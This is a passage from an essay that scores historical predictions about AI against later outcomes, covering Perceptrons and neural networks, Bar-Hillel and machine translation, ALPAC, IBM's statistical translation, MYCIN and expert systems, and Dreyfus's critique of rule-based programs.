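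Many researchers had left the field by the time the book came out. Widrow's enthusiasm had faded by about 1965, when his group was having more success with adaptive antennas that blocked interference. A group at the Stanford Research Institute, which had built a neural network machine called Minos, ran short of money and ideas around the same time. Its members hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them the programming language LISP, and moved on to Shakey, a mobile robot that ran on symbolic programs. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until he died in a boating accident in 1971, but he was short of funds. Marvin Denicoff, who handled research funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared.

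The critics had some influence on these departures. Minsky had argued with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s and had published objections to perceptrons in 1961. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) presented some of their work on the geometry of recognition two years before the book. Olazaran concludes that their arguments did damage before 1969 and that the book was the final push. But Widrow and two members of the Stanford Research Institute group all described struggling with the training problem themselves, so the field would probably have shrunk even without the proofs about parity.

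The book's proofs about single-layer machines mattered less than what people concluded from them. Olazaran found that people widely took the proofs to show that the whole neural network approach was not worth pursuing. The mathematician David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, objected to this in a 1970 review. He wrote that perceptron researchers regarded the simple machine as a temporary handhold, whereas Minsky and Papert treated it as the final structure. He also pointed out that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, or whether an intricate spiral is connected. This second objection works only if the aim is to imitate human perception, and not if an engineer needs a machine to count dots. His first objection was much stronger, because it identified the exact limit of the proofs, which covered only single-layer machines.

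Olazaran argues more generally that nothing in the criticism was compelling in itself, and that it prevailed because the critics had stronger support, including from the funding agencies and the growing success of symbolic AI. This goes too far as a claim about the theorems. Researchers could dispute whether parity was important, but not whether a low-order perceptron could compute it. His argument fits the conjecture much better. In 1969 Block had only promising hints from networks with more layers, and Minsky and Papert had only their intuition, so money and reputation could easily influence which side people believed.

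Papert gave his own version of the history in *One AI or Many?* (1988), when neural networks were back in fashion. He cast neural networks as Snow White, and himself and Minsky as the huntsmen sent to kill her so that symbolic AI could keep the Defense Department's money. In the fairy tale the huntsman brings back a pig's heart instead, and Papert's point is that readers took the book as proof that neural networks were dead, when they were not. He admitted to "some hostility" behind the research and said that he and Minsky had thought neural networks were wasting funds. But he maintained that they had wanted to understand which tasks suit perceptrons, and that more than half the book described things perceptrons can do. He blamed the misreading on a habit in AI of looking for one universal mechanism and judging each candidate as either good or bad.

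This is hard to reconcile with what Minsky said in 1981, before the revival. In interviews for a New Yorker profile, he said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 but that "our book put a stop to those". Both accounts can be partly true, since an author can want to understand a machine and also want others to stop building it. Neither affects the score, which depends on what the pair wrote in 1969.

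### How the conjecture failed

Backpropagation gave researchers the general training procedure they had been missing. Its 1986 demonstration used units whose output rises smoothly, so every small change in a weight affects the output and shows which way to adjust the weight. When the output instead jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, a small change usually has no effect. Backpropagation has no guarantee like Rosenblatt's, because it can settle on weights that are not the best available. It revived the field because it worked well, without the powerful theorem that Minsky and Papert had been waiting for.

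Minsky and Papert were not persuaded at first. In 1988 they reissued *Perceptrons* with a new chapter defending its argument, which Papert summarised in his essay. In one of the best-known new experiments, a network had needed 2,232 repetitions of the training cycle to learn exclusive-or, a task with four possible inputs. Papert thought all the published examples were toy problems of this sort. Nobody had shown that the networks would still perform well at a realistic size, so he thought the new theories might be "built on quicksand", and he expected networks to scale very badly.

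The worry had some mathematical basis. The 1969 book had shown that combining two easy tasks can produce a very hard one for a perceptron. If the retina is divided into three equal regions, A, B and C, a perceptron of order 1 can test whether A has more lit points than C, and another can test whether B has more than C. But Liu sets out the proof that testing for both at once has no bounded order, meaning that the features must depend on more and more points as the retina grows. A many-layered network avoids this problem by using a hidden unit for each comparison and an output unit that requires both. This works only if the hidden units can receive input from whole regions, and in 1988 nobody could be sure that training would find such arrangements in large networks.

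Papert also doubted that better hardware explained the revival, because the influential demonstrations ran on small computers and researchers could easily have done them in 1970. A 1989 article by Naomi Freundlich, revisited in Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, credited cheap memory and greater computer power as well as better learning rules. Papert seems right about the first demonstrations, which depended more on a new procedure than on better hardware. Hardware and data became decisive later, when researchers wanted networks to solve more than toy problems. In *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field, Mitchell recalls that neural networks lost favour again in the 1990s and early 2000s. They came to dominate image recognition only in the 2010s, once researchers had large collections of labelled pictures and processors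 fast enough to train networks on them.

The language models that now lead the field are many-layered networks, so on the evidence up to the end of 2026, the conjecture that adding layers would be sterile was badly wrong, although a check after ten years would have supported it. The 1988 warning about scaling was also wrong, since enlarging the networks turned out to be one of the main ways to improve them. Critics have since raised other objections to many-layered networks, but those objections do not show that adding layers was sterile.

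Both the theorems and the conjecture concerned neural networks, not AI as a whole. Minsky was among the most optimistic people in AI, and Muehlhauser quotes him writing in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He expected neural networks to fail and machines to succeed by other means. The conjecture was wrong even though it covered only one approach and came from two people who knew that approach extremely well.

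### Shannon's prediction of 1963

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, made a more careful forecast. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, he divided attempts to simulate the brain into logical, heuristic and neurological approaches, the last of which imitated the brain at the level of its nerve cells. Shannon called the neurological approach important and thought it had a "long-range future", but he expected few spectacular results within a decade or two unless there was a real breakthrough in neurophysiology. Researchers had to guess a great deal about how nerve cells work and connect, and their simulated networks had at most a few thousand cells, whereas he put the number in a human brain at about ten billion.

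Shannon's prediction held for the longer of his two periods, which ended in 1983, three years before the demonstration of backpropagation. "Spectacular" is a loose measure, but it is hard to name a neural network from those 20 years that would qualify, and Rich's textbook was still dismissing the idea in 1983. Shannon was also right about the long-range future, which the "sterile" conjecture got wrong. *Perceptrons* expressed scepticism about much the same research at much the same time, and the main difference is that Shannon put a limit on how long he expected the disappointment to last.

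Shannon's dates were more accurate than his reasons. The size of the networks did turn out to matter, but the breakthrough that revived them was a training procedure, not a discovery about nerve cells. He also predicted remarkable advances over the next ten or twenty years in heuristic programming, which uses rules of thumb to guide a program's search. SHRDLU and the first commercial expert systems appeared in that period, but they worked only within narrow limits, so whether they count as remarkable is debatable.

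## Hand-written grammars and expert systems

While Rosenblatt was building perceptrons, other researchers were trying to make computers translate using hand-written dictionaries and grammar rules. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had worked on machine translation since 1951, when he was probably the only person in the world spending most of his time on it. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimated that this work occupied the equivalent of more than 200 full-time staff in 1958 and cost about $3 million. Many groups were aiming for fully automatic translation as good as a qualified human translator's, and Erwin Reifler, who led one of the largest, thought the remaining linguistic problems would soon be solved for several important languages. Bar-Hillel visited almost all the major American groups in late 1958 and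 came away convinced that they would never achieve fully automatic translation of that quality.

### The box in the pen

He set out his main argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). It uses a short children's story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The key sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator into most other languages has to choose between two words. Every competent reader chooses the playpen. Grammar doesn't help, because "pen" is a noun either way, and a dictionary only lists the two meanings. Readers get it right because they know roughly how big these things are, and a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen.

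Bar-Hillel considered the remedies that other researchers favoured. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested that a machine could work out a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who use their own knowledge, but that a machine could take in the whole book and still not know the size of a playpen. Others proposed a thesaurus, so that a program could pick the sense most closely related to the neighbouring words. Because pens and inkstands both belong to writing, the program would choose the writing sense of "pen" both in "The pen was in the inkstand", where it is right, and in "The inkstand was in the pen", where the pen is a playpen.

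Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone should give the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this hopeless, because the machine would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary. A programmer could add a rule about boxes and pens, but the next example would need a different one. Even an encyclopedia would leave out most of what people know, since they work much of it out when they need it. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might one day make such inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them in the circumstances where a person would.

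He also accepted that such sentences might be rare, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as some occurred, anyone who wanted translations of human quality would need an editor. He warned against measuring progress by the number of possibilities a program had eliminated. A 20-word Russian sentence might allow tens of thousands of combinations of English words. A program that settled 16 words and left three choices for each of the other four would cut this to 81, and its builders might feel they had nearly finished. But the four remaining words would be the hard ones, and some would stay "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

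### Current methods or any program?

Bar-Hillel's texts can be read in two ways. In the appendix, he wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to choose the right sense of "pen". In the main survey, he called his argument an almost complete demonstration that the goal was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". Both claims apply to every digital computer, but only for one task.

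Bar-Hillel was more cautious elsewhere. In the appendix he also wrote of the "foreseeable future", and in the survey's conclusion he said only that nobody at the time knew how to build a machine with the necessary knowledge. He predicted that the group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which was still aiming at full automation, would end up studying learning machines. He did not believe that machines without the ability to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would ever consistently produce high-quality translations. He called speculation about learning machines exciting but left them out of the survey.

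Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) was harsher. He wrote in *The Future of Machine Translation*, published in the Times Literary Supplement, that the quality of automatic translation would "never approach" that of qualified translators, even for scientific texts. He called ideas about learning machines premature at best. But he also wrote that the field was at an impasse from which it was unlikely to emerge "without a radical change in the whole approach", which leaves open the possibility that a different approach would work.

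Later readers have mostly remembered the strong version of Bar-Hillel's claim. In *Five Generations of MT* (1979), the computer scientist Wilks took Bar-Hillel to mean that good machine translation was impossible in theory as well as in practice. Wilks contrasted this with Minsky, who thought much the same evidence had defined the task and that AI researchers should get on with it. But by 1971, in a passage Wilks quotes, Bar-Hillel was writing that high-quality translation was possible only if the machine had in some appropriate sense understood the text, which is a condition a machine might meet.

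The prediction can be read broadly, as saying that no digital computer will translate as well as a qualified person, or narrowly, as saying that no program will do so unless it learns. It is fairest to score both readings, and both held at the ten-year check in 1970.

### What ALPAC found

Bar-Hillel advised pairing the machine with a human editor. He thought a concentrated effort could produce translation centres with competitive costs in three to five years. The American government was paying for much of the research, and its Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) investigated whether this was happening. ALPAC (1966) reported tests in which people read Russian scientific articles in three forms: raw machine output, machine output corrected by an editor, and human translation. The readers did worse with both kinds of machine translation than with human translation.

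| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The committee also printed four systems' translations of passages from one article on space biology. One system turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". Another wrote "cages of different fabrics" where the author meant cells of different tissues, because the Russian words have both meanings. A biology glossary would have prevented that mistake, but Bar-Hillel had warned that such glossaries fail silently in the exceptional text where a word has its other meaning.

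Machine translation with human editing didn't save much money. The Air Force's own translation division spent $36 per 1,000 Russian words on it, compared with $40 for staff translators and $33 for outside contractors. Another government service charged $16 per 1,000 words of English for human translations that experts judged better. Bar-Hillel's hopeful forecast about machines and editors had therefore failed on his own timetable. He had partly conceded this in 1962, when he wrote that no such partnership was economic yet.

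ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", but did not say how long this would remain true. The committee thought a sudden success very unlikely, though it wrote that nobody could rule one out. It also printed a letter from Victor Yngve of the MIT group, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible and economical but thought the date was "anybody's guess". The committee wanted the government to keep supporting computational linguistics as a science, without expecting better translations from it soon. Its claim was much more limited than Bar-Hillel's, because it concerned what anyone could foresee in 1966 and set no permanent limit on what computers could do. Wilks (1994), in *Stone Soup and the French Room*, points out that people often forget how much the report was about economics.

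A committee that advises sponsors can help make its own forecast come true. A few months after the report appeared, Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had translation projects. According to the textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government cancelled all its funding for them. Slow progress in the United States after 1966 is therefore weak evidence that the technical problem was as hard as the committee thought.

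Work continued anyway, and by the ten-year check in 1976 the prediction had only partly held. No system could translate general scientific text to a professional standard. But SYSTRAN, a program with large hand-built dictionaries and rules, was entering use at the European institutions, and Wilks credits its builders with showing that customers would pay for translations of modest quality at the right price. Researchers in Montreal had hoped that a program called METEO would translate official documents. It ended up translating weather reports, a more predictable kind of text, and according to Wilks people were still using it three decades later.

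### IBM's statistics and the ceiling that Wilks expected

In 1988 a group at IBM presented a method that needed almost no linguistic knowledge. To translate a French sentence f, its program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

where P(e) is the probability that someone would write the English sentence at all, and P(f | e) is the probability of the French sentence given that English one. The two parts correct each other. For "J'ai faim", a word-by-word comparison favours "I have hunger", but English speakers write "I am hungry" so much more often that the first probability can outweigh the second.

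The program estimated these probabilities by counting. For P(e) it used a trigram model, which gives the probability of each word given the two before it, based on counts from about 100 million words of text. For P(f | e) it used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both languages, after another program had matched up the sentences. The group was proud of not needing French speakers, and Wilks called this a "French Room", comparing it to Searle's Chinese room.

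Wilks had spent much of his career building translation programs that represented meaning with symbols. He thought that purely statistical translation had a natural ceiling, and that IBM's system had already reached it, at about 40% of sentences translated acceptably. In a keynote address the same year, *Some notes on the state of the art* (1994), he put the figure at 50% to 65%, depending on how closely the test sentences resembled the training text, but still thought statistical methods alone had "almost certainly reached a ceiling". In tests that the Defense Department's research agency supervised, IBM's system did significantly worse than SYSTRAN on texts that neither had trained on. By then IBM's researchers were adding tables of word endings and labels for word senses. Wilks compared this to the folk tale of stone soup, in which the flavour comes from everything except the stone, and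 concluded that "the pure statistics hypothesis has failed."

Wilks gave several reasons for expecting statistical translation to hit a ceiling. The program that matched up the sentences was right only about 80% of the time. A trigram model also can't represent the many connections between words that are more than three apart. Some choices seemed to need reasoning about the world. To translate "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall" into a language with grammatical gender, a translator may have to know that "several" means the women. Wilks could not imagine a serious statistical method that would get this right.

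The three-word limit was an obstacle. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word sequences and 160,000 trillion four-word sequences, so no collection of text could supply useful counts for most of them. Wilks admitted that any pattern in language would show up in a large enough collection, but thought that collecting and processing that much text was impractical. He wrote that generating whole novels would be trivial if programs could use chains of 75,000 words.

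### How learning systems overtook the rules

For about ten years Wilks looked right. In an introduction he added to *Five Generations of MT* in 2007, he recalled that statistical translation lost momentum in the 1990s because it hadn't clearly beaten SYSTRAN, and that it returned in the new millennium after similar methods had taken over most other work on language. The newer statistical systems stored translations of whole phrases as well as single words. In 2007 Google replaced SYSTRAN in its online translator with its own statistical system.

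Neural networks then removed the three-word limit. A network represents each word as a list of numbers instead of keeping a separate count for every sequence of words. Words with similar uses get similar lists, so what the network learns from one sentence carries over to others it has never seen. From about 2014 researchers trained networks to take in a whole sentence and write its translation, and Google began switching to this method in 2016. The transformer began as a translation system. Language models can now take in more than 75,000 words at once. Wilks had also objected that few pairs of languages have anything like the Canadian proceedings. Language models get around this problem because they learn a great deal from text in a single language.

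At the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, researchers compare the leading systems on the same texts. In 2025 the organisers chose difficult texts and subtitled their findings "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". General-purpose language models were among the strongest systems. Translation quality is still worse for languages with little text to learn from.

Wilks's prediction was paradigm-bound, and it concerned the approach that was about to replace his own. If that approach was counting three-word sequences, he was right, since nobody got good translations that way. But IBM's core principle was that a program could learn to translate from text, without linguists writing down the knowledge it needed. Neural systems follow that principle more strictly than IBM's own researchers did by 1994. Under the rule for deciding whether a changed approach is still the same one, the prediction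 was therefore arguable after ten years and had failed by 2026. Wilks also expected translation systems to go on using symbolic structures, and the leading systems have none that people wrote. Whether networks develop something like a grammar during training is a separate dispute.

He was quicker than most to see that he might have misjudged IBM's method, and wrote in *Machine translation* (1996) that AI researchers, himself included, should perhaps have been more positive about it.

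Whether Bar-Hillel was right depends on how broadly his prediction is read. His standard was an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes, and language models now meet it for many ordinary texts in the major languages. The broad prediction, that no program would meet this standard, has therefore failed. The narrow one, which covers only programs that don't learn, still holds. Language models also correctly interpret "pen" as a playpen in his example, "The box was in the pen." They have surely seen this famous sentence in training, but they handle newly written sentences of the same kind too.

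He was right that good translation needs knowledge of the world, and the attempt to write that knowledge down by hand never produced a general translator. But he assumed that people would have to put the knowledge into the machine. A network can learn much of it from text, because knowing which objects fit inside others, for example, helps it predict the next word. Weaver's idea about surrounding words worked once the machine had first learned from a vast number of other texts.

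Bar-Hillel had also told researchers not to expect much from statistics, and never to let a machine choose a word purely because it was the most frequent translation. This was a poor forecast about methods, but Bar-Hillel was right to worry that mistakes would be hard to notice in smooth, grammatical output. Readers might unknowingly act on a wrong translation, and fluent systems still have this fault.

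### MYCIN and the patient with cholera

Expert systems avoided the problem of open-ended knowledge by covering only narrow subjects. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Doctors answered its questions about symptoms, suspected organisms and laboratory results, and it applied if-then rules to recommend antibiotics. It could also explain its reasoning. Doctors typed single words or standard phrases, so the program didn't have to understand ordinary English.

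McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reported that within its field MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. He also reported that, when told a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but by then the patient would probably have died from the untreated diarrhoea. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but not illness or death.

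McCarthy called such programs brittle because people could not easily extend them beyond what their designers had planned, and because the programs usually could not detect when a problem was beyond their limits. MYCIN gave its answer on cholera in the same form as any other, whereas a doctor who knows little about the disease can at least tell that the case is unfamiliar and ask someone. McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user had the common sense it lacked, and a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea.

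His remedy was to express common sense in formal terms, which he had advocated since 1958 and admitted had proved very difficult. He therefore predicted a limit for expert systems without common sense, not for rule-based programs in general. He predicted that "many important applications" would need abilities these systems lacked. The prediction is too vague to score precisely, but its direction was right, since expert systems remained confined to narrow jobs.

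### The warnings of 1984 and 1986

Expert systems were at their most fashionable in 1984, when a panel at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's conference discussed whether the field was heading for trouble. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed the discussion. Most of the panellists were fairly hopeful, and they talked more about money than about what the programs could do, though people often cite the discussion as a prediction of the slump at the end of the decade.

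Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the large government projects collapsed, every start-up failed and researchers renamed their work to avoid the label "AI". He said some people were calling this an "AI Winter", but he didn't think it or even a milder version was very likely. Ron Ohlander, who managed research funding at the Defense Department, expected a shake-out among expert-system companies fairly soon, but he expected government support to hold up and described his outlook as "rather positive". John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had created XCON (then called R1), doubted that disappointed customers would abandon the technology. The shake-out came as Ohlander expected, and enthusiasm fell further than the two McDermotts had expected.

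Two panellists objected to the technology itself. Schank had met a property developer who believed that an expert system contained everything a specialist knows, and had to tell him that nobody knew how to do that yet. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University complained that people saw a working program and assumed that a bigger one of the same simple design, with perhaps 30,000 rules, could do anything. He thought the existing technology could still handle a reasonable number of problems that needed a lot of knowledge and little problem-solving. He forecast an "AI dusk" instead of a winter, in which the useful techniques would develop separately while researchers returned to the hard questions. This was the most accurate forecast of the day for the technology, though not for the companies' finances.

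Hubert Dreyfus, who had attacked the field's early claims in a 1965 report, developed a more detailed objection with his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they described five stages of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. Novices follow explicit rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed when learning to drive. Experts have met thousands of cases and recognize a situation and what to do about it without working through rules. A knowledge engineer who asks an expert for rules therefore gets something closer to what the expert learned as a beginner. The brothers concluded that expert systems built on such rules might become competent, but would not consistently match the experts who supplied the rules in fields where people rely on this kind of intuition. They made an exception for jobs like XCON's, in which even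 experienced people have to calculate their way through combinations of parts.

This prediction is about one approach to AI, and it comes with a reason and a usable measure. MYCIN's results already counted against it. A defender could reply that those tests gave doctors only the typed facts that the program received, without anything they would notice at the bedside. That is a reasonable objection to the tests, but accepting only bedside comparisons makes the prediction much harder to refute. Chess is another difficult case for the prediction. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, just after the ten-year check, using an evaluation of positions that experts had helped to write. But it won largely by examining around 200 million positions a second, which is hardly what the brothers meant by a system of experts' rules. The prediction held for most expert systems and failed, or came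 close to failing, for the best of them.

### What expert systems achieved and where they stopped

Expert systems saved some companies a lot of money. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, by 1988 the Digital Equipment Corporation had 40 of them in use, and the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development, with estimated savings of $10 million a year. Anyone who had predicted that rule-based programs would never be commercially useful would have been wrong.

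But the systems didn't grow into general specialists, for more ordinary reasons than the Dreyfus brothers' account of intuition suggested. McCarthy asked experts whether doctors might buy MYCIN for their own small computers. Some said yes, if somebody kept it up to date. It had no information on the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, which doctors identified only after its developers had finished, and it answered any unfamiliar name with "unrecognized response". Others thought it was fit only for experiments because it couldn't recognize its own limits. McCarthy suspected that this second group underestimated doctors. Neither group complained that MYCIN's recommendations were worse than a specialist's.

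XCON had the same trouble with upkeep on a larger scale. In a 1987 paper, Elliot Soloway and two colleagues reported that it had grown to about 6,200 rules, roughly half of which changed every year as Digital altered its products. When rules can trigger one another, anyone editing one has to work out how the change affects the rest, so every addition makes the next change harder. Chandrasekaran had raised a related difficulty at the 1984 panel, saying that analysing what an expert knows was hard to teach and that people using the same tools produced very different results.

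The predicted limit was real, but the evidence supports some of the predicted reasons for it better than others. The brittleness McCarthy described explains why a program that did well in tests was risky outside the area it was built for. Bar-Hillel's point about translation also applies, because there is no clear limit to the facts that might matter, and new ones keep appearing. The evidence is weaker for the Dreyfus brothers' claim that intuition put the last stage of skill out of reach, because these programs often had trouble with upkeep and unfamiliar cases before anyone could establish whether the claim was true. Later work gives their claim some support, since the programs that came to rival specialists at reading medical images learned from large numbers of examples.

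Defenders of hand-written rules object to calling any of this a failure. Much useful software still uses them, including programs that calculate taxes, warn pharmacists about dangerous drug combinations, or check that the parts of an order fit together. Companies like rules because people can inspect them, change them when the law changes, and show an auditor why the program reached its answer. In translation, SYSTRAN's quality varied much less from text to text than that of IBM's statistical system. Chandrasekaran argued that even an abandoned expert system could be worth the effort, because a company might study some part of its business for months and find that eighteen rules were enough.

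The defenders are right that rules remain useful, and expert systems did not simply disappear, as is often said. But this doesn't refute the critics, who mostly doubted that such programs would come to match the range and judgement of a human specialist. A tax program can be reliable for 30 years without getting any closer to that. Name changes also make it hard to count the expert systems still in use. A manager from a large company told the 1984 panel that his group had already begun to say "knowledge systems" instead of "expert systems" and was trying to stop using the term "AI".

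## Dreyfus on rule-based programs

Twenty-one years before *Mind over Machine*, Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, made a much broader attack on AI. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) was based on an informal talk he gave in August 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute, which printed the paper. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. Some people now cite the report as a correct forecast that rule-based programs would stall, while others cite it as a failed forecast that computers would stall.

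### A pattern of early success

Dreyfus divided the field into game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and saw much the same history in each. Researchers got dramatic results on simple tasks, or poor results on hard ones, and made confident predictions, but then their progress slowed.

In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A chess program that he wrote with Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960. Dreyfus found only one improvement in nine years of chess programs: they now played on a full board instead of a six-by-six one, though still badly. The same three researchers wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous treatise on logic, but their more ambitious General Problem Solver ran into difficulties that Newell himself described as mostly unsolved. Herbert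 Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems about numbers within three years, but this did not happen. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and Dreyfus thought they had mostly learned how complicated language is.

Dreyfus suggested two explanations for the slowdown. Progress might be getting steadily harder, as acceleration does near the speed of light, or the researchers might be using an approach that could never reach its goal, like a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. The slowdown alone didn't show that the approach had a limit, so to support the second explanation he had to say what people could do that programs could not.

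### What Dreyfus thought programs lacked

One of the three abilities Dreyfus named is fringe consciousness, the background awareness that steers a person's attention. A chess player asked to think aloud said, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then began working through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a person examines considerably fewer than 100 positions before moving, too few to find such a piece by checking everything. Dreyfus concluded that players zero in on an interesting part of the board and then "count out" the moves there, whereas programs can only count.

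People can also tell the essential from the accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program planned solutions to logic puzzles by ignoring unimportant changes to a formula. But the programmers had decided beforehand that eight of the twelve permitted operations were essential and four were not. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that took insight.

Ambiguity tolerance is the ability to make a meaning only as precise as the situation requires. "Stand near me" means one thing when said to a child in a crowd, but might mean a mile away when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Recognising an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne takes all three abilities together. Dreyfus called this combination perspicuous grouping and treated it as a fourth ability, derived from the others.

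All this describes how people think, and a machine might get the same results in another way. Dreyfus accepted that, and wrote that nobody could fix a limit to how close clever rules of thumb might come. His case for a limit rested on the information a machine can use. He thought that a digital computer can only take in separate, exact facts, and that this causes trouble in everyday life for three reasons:

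- The relevant facts may have no end. A program that bets on horse races could consider each horse's age, jockey and past results, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. If the program checks every such possibility, it never finishes. If it leaves some out, it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.
- Planning requires a sense of what is essential. If a second program has to supply that, it needs the same sense, and so does the program that supplies the second one.
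- The context determines what each word means, but the words make up the context. A machine that needs exact meanings would have to settle every word before it could settle any.

### Four areas of activity

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities into four areas, according to how much they depend on these abilities.

| Area | Examples | Prospect for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Memorising nonsense syllables; translating word by word | Good |
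| II. Non-formal | Everyday language; riddles; recognising distorted patterns | None |
| III. Simple formal | Noughts and crosses; checkers; reading a typed page | Good, with more progress to come |
| IV. Complex formal | Chess; Go; harder mathematical proofs | Success only "to a small extent" |

Chess and Go are in the last area because a computer could in principle calculate them completely, but the number of possible continuations grows too fast to do so in practice. Programmers therefore try to give the machine some human judgement about which moves look promising. Dreyfus thought this judgement depended on the abilities that programs lacked.

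Dreyfus (1972) expanded the report into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, and renumbered the areas, making chess Area III and everyday language Area IV. Anyone who combines quotations from the two texts can easily attribute to him a claim about the wrong area.

Most of these claims belong on the fourth rung of the ladder of scope, which covers all digital computers. Dreyfus did not go as far as the top rung. He wrote that significant progress on language and chess "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing example was the human brain. He thought engineers might eventually build such a machine, perhaps an analogue one that used chemical solutions. Until then, he wanted people and computers to work together. He thought a chess player who chose the interesting part of the board and let a machine count out the moves would be a formidable opponent. He was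 right for a while, since teams of people and computers beat the best programs in the early 2000s.

Dreyfus's evidence was much narrower than his conclusions. Nearly all the programs he discussed relied on rules or features that people had supplied. Many groups were experimenting with perceptrons at the time, but his bibliography of 43 works includes nothing by Rosenblatt.

### Chess, Go and language as tests

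The phrase "to a small extent" is too vague to score. But Dreyfus also wrote of chess that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot." He immediately added that for chess this was only a practical objection, so it is fair to treat the claim as a forecast of what would happen in practice.

| Claim | Scope | After ten years (1975) | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that work from hand-written rules will not cope with everyday language | One approach | Held | Held |
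| Digital computers will not cope with everyday language | All digital computers | Held | Failed |
| People will always be able to win some chess games against computers | All digital computers | Held | Failed |

In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet McCarthy that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, mainly by searching through possible moves, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat anyone. Dreyfus was probably right about how people play chess, but wrong to think that a machine would have to play like them to win. He had noticed that programs without rules of thumb did at least as well as programs with them wherever anyone had compared the two. This could have led him to expect that faster machines would win by search alone.

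Go supports Dreyfus's reasoning much better. Programs that relied on search alone never reached professional standard. AlphaGo did, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In his 1972 book, Dreyfus had written that chess programs needed something like a master's way of seeing parts of the board as promising or threatening. AlphaGo's networks do roughly this for Go. But AlphaGo ran on digital computers, and Dreyfus had found it hard to see how a digital computer could do this, because all its calculations are discrete.

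In his table of the four areas, Dreyfus wrote "None" as the kind of program that could do non-formal tasks, which included handling ordinary language, guessing riddles, and recognising faces and badly distorted handwriting. Hand-written rules never produced a program that could handle ordinary language. Language models handle it well and can also guess riddles, and related networks can do both kinds of recognition.

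Both ways of citing the report are therefore accurate, because predicting that no digital computer will do something implies that no rule-based program will do it. But a historian who counts the narrow prediction as a separate success credits Dreyfus with a claim he made only as part of a broader, mistaken one.

### What he meant by "digital computer"

Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus only ever meant the narrow claim, which would make that criticism unfair. He considers the report's criticisms of 1960s AI largely correct and the reasons behind them roughly right, and he blames the sweeping statements about digital computers on loose wording.

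Some passages suggest that Dreyfus was objecting to one approach to AI rather than to AI as a whole. He conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including those in a brain. He quoted Bar-Hillel's view that good translation would require machines that learn, and agreed that a translating computer would have to learn about the world. In 1972 he wrote that he was arguing only against the current attempt to program fully formed adult intelligence. He left open whether a "child computer" could reach adult intelligence by learning.

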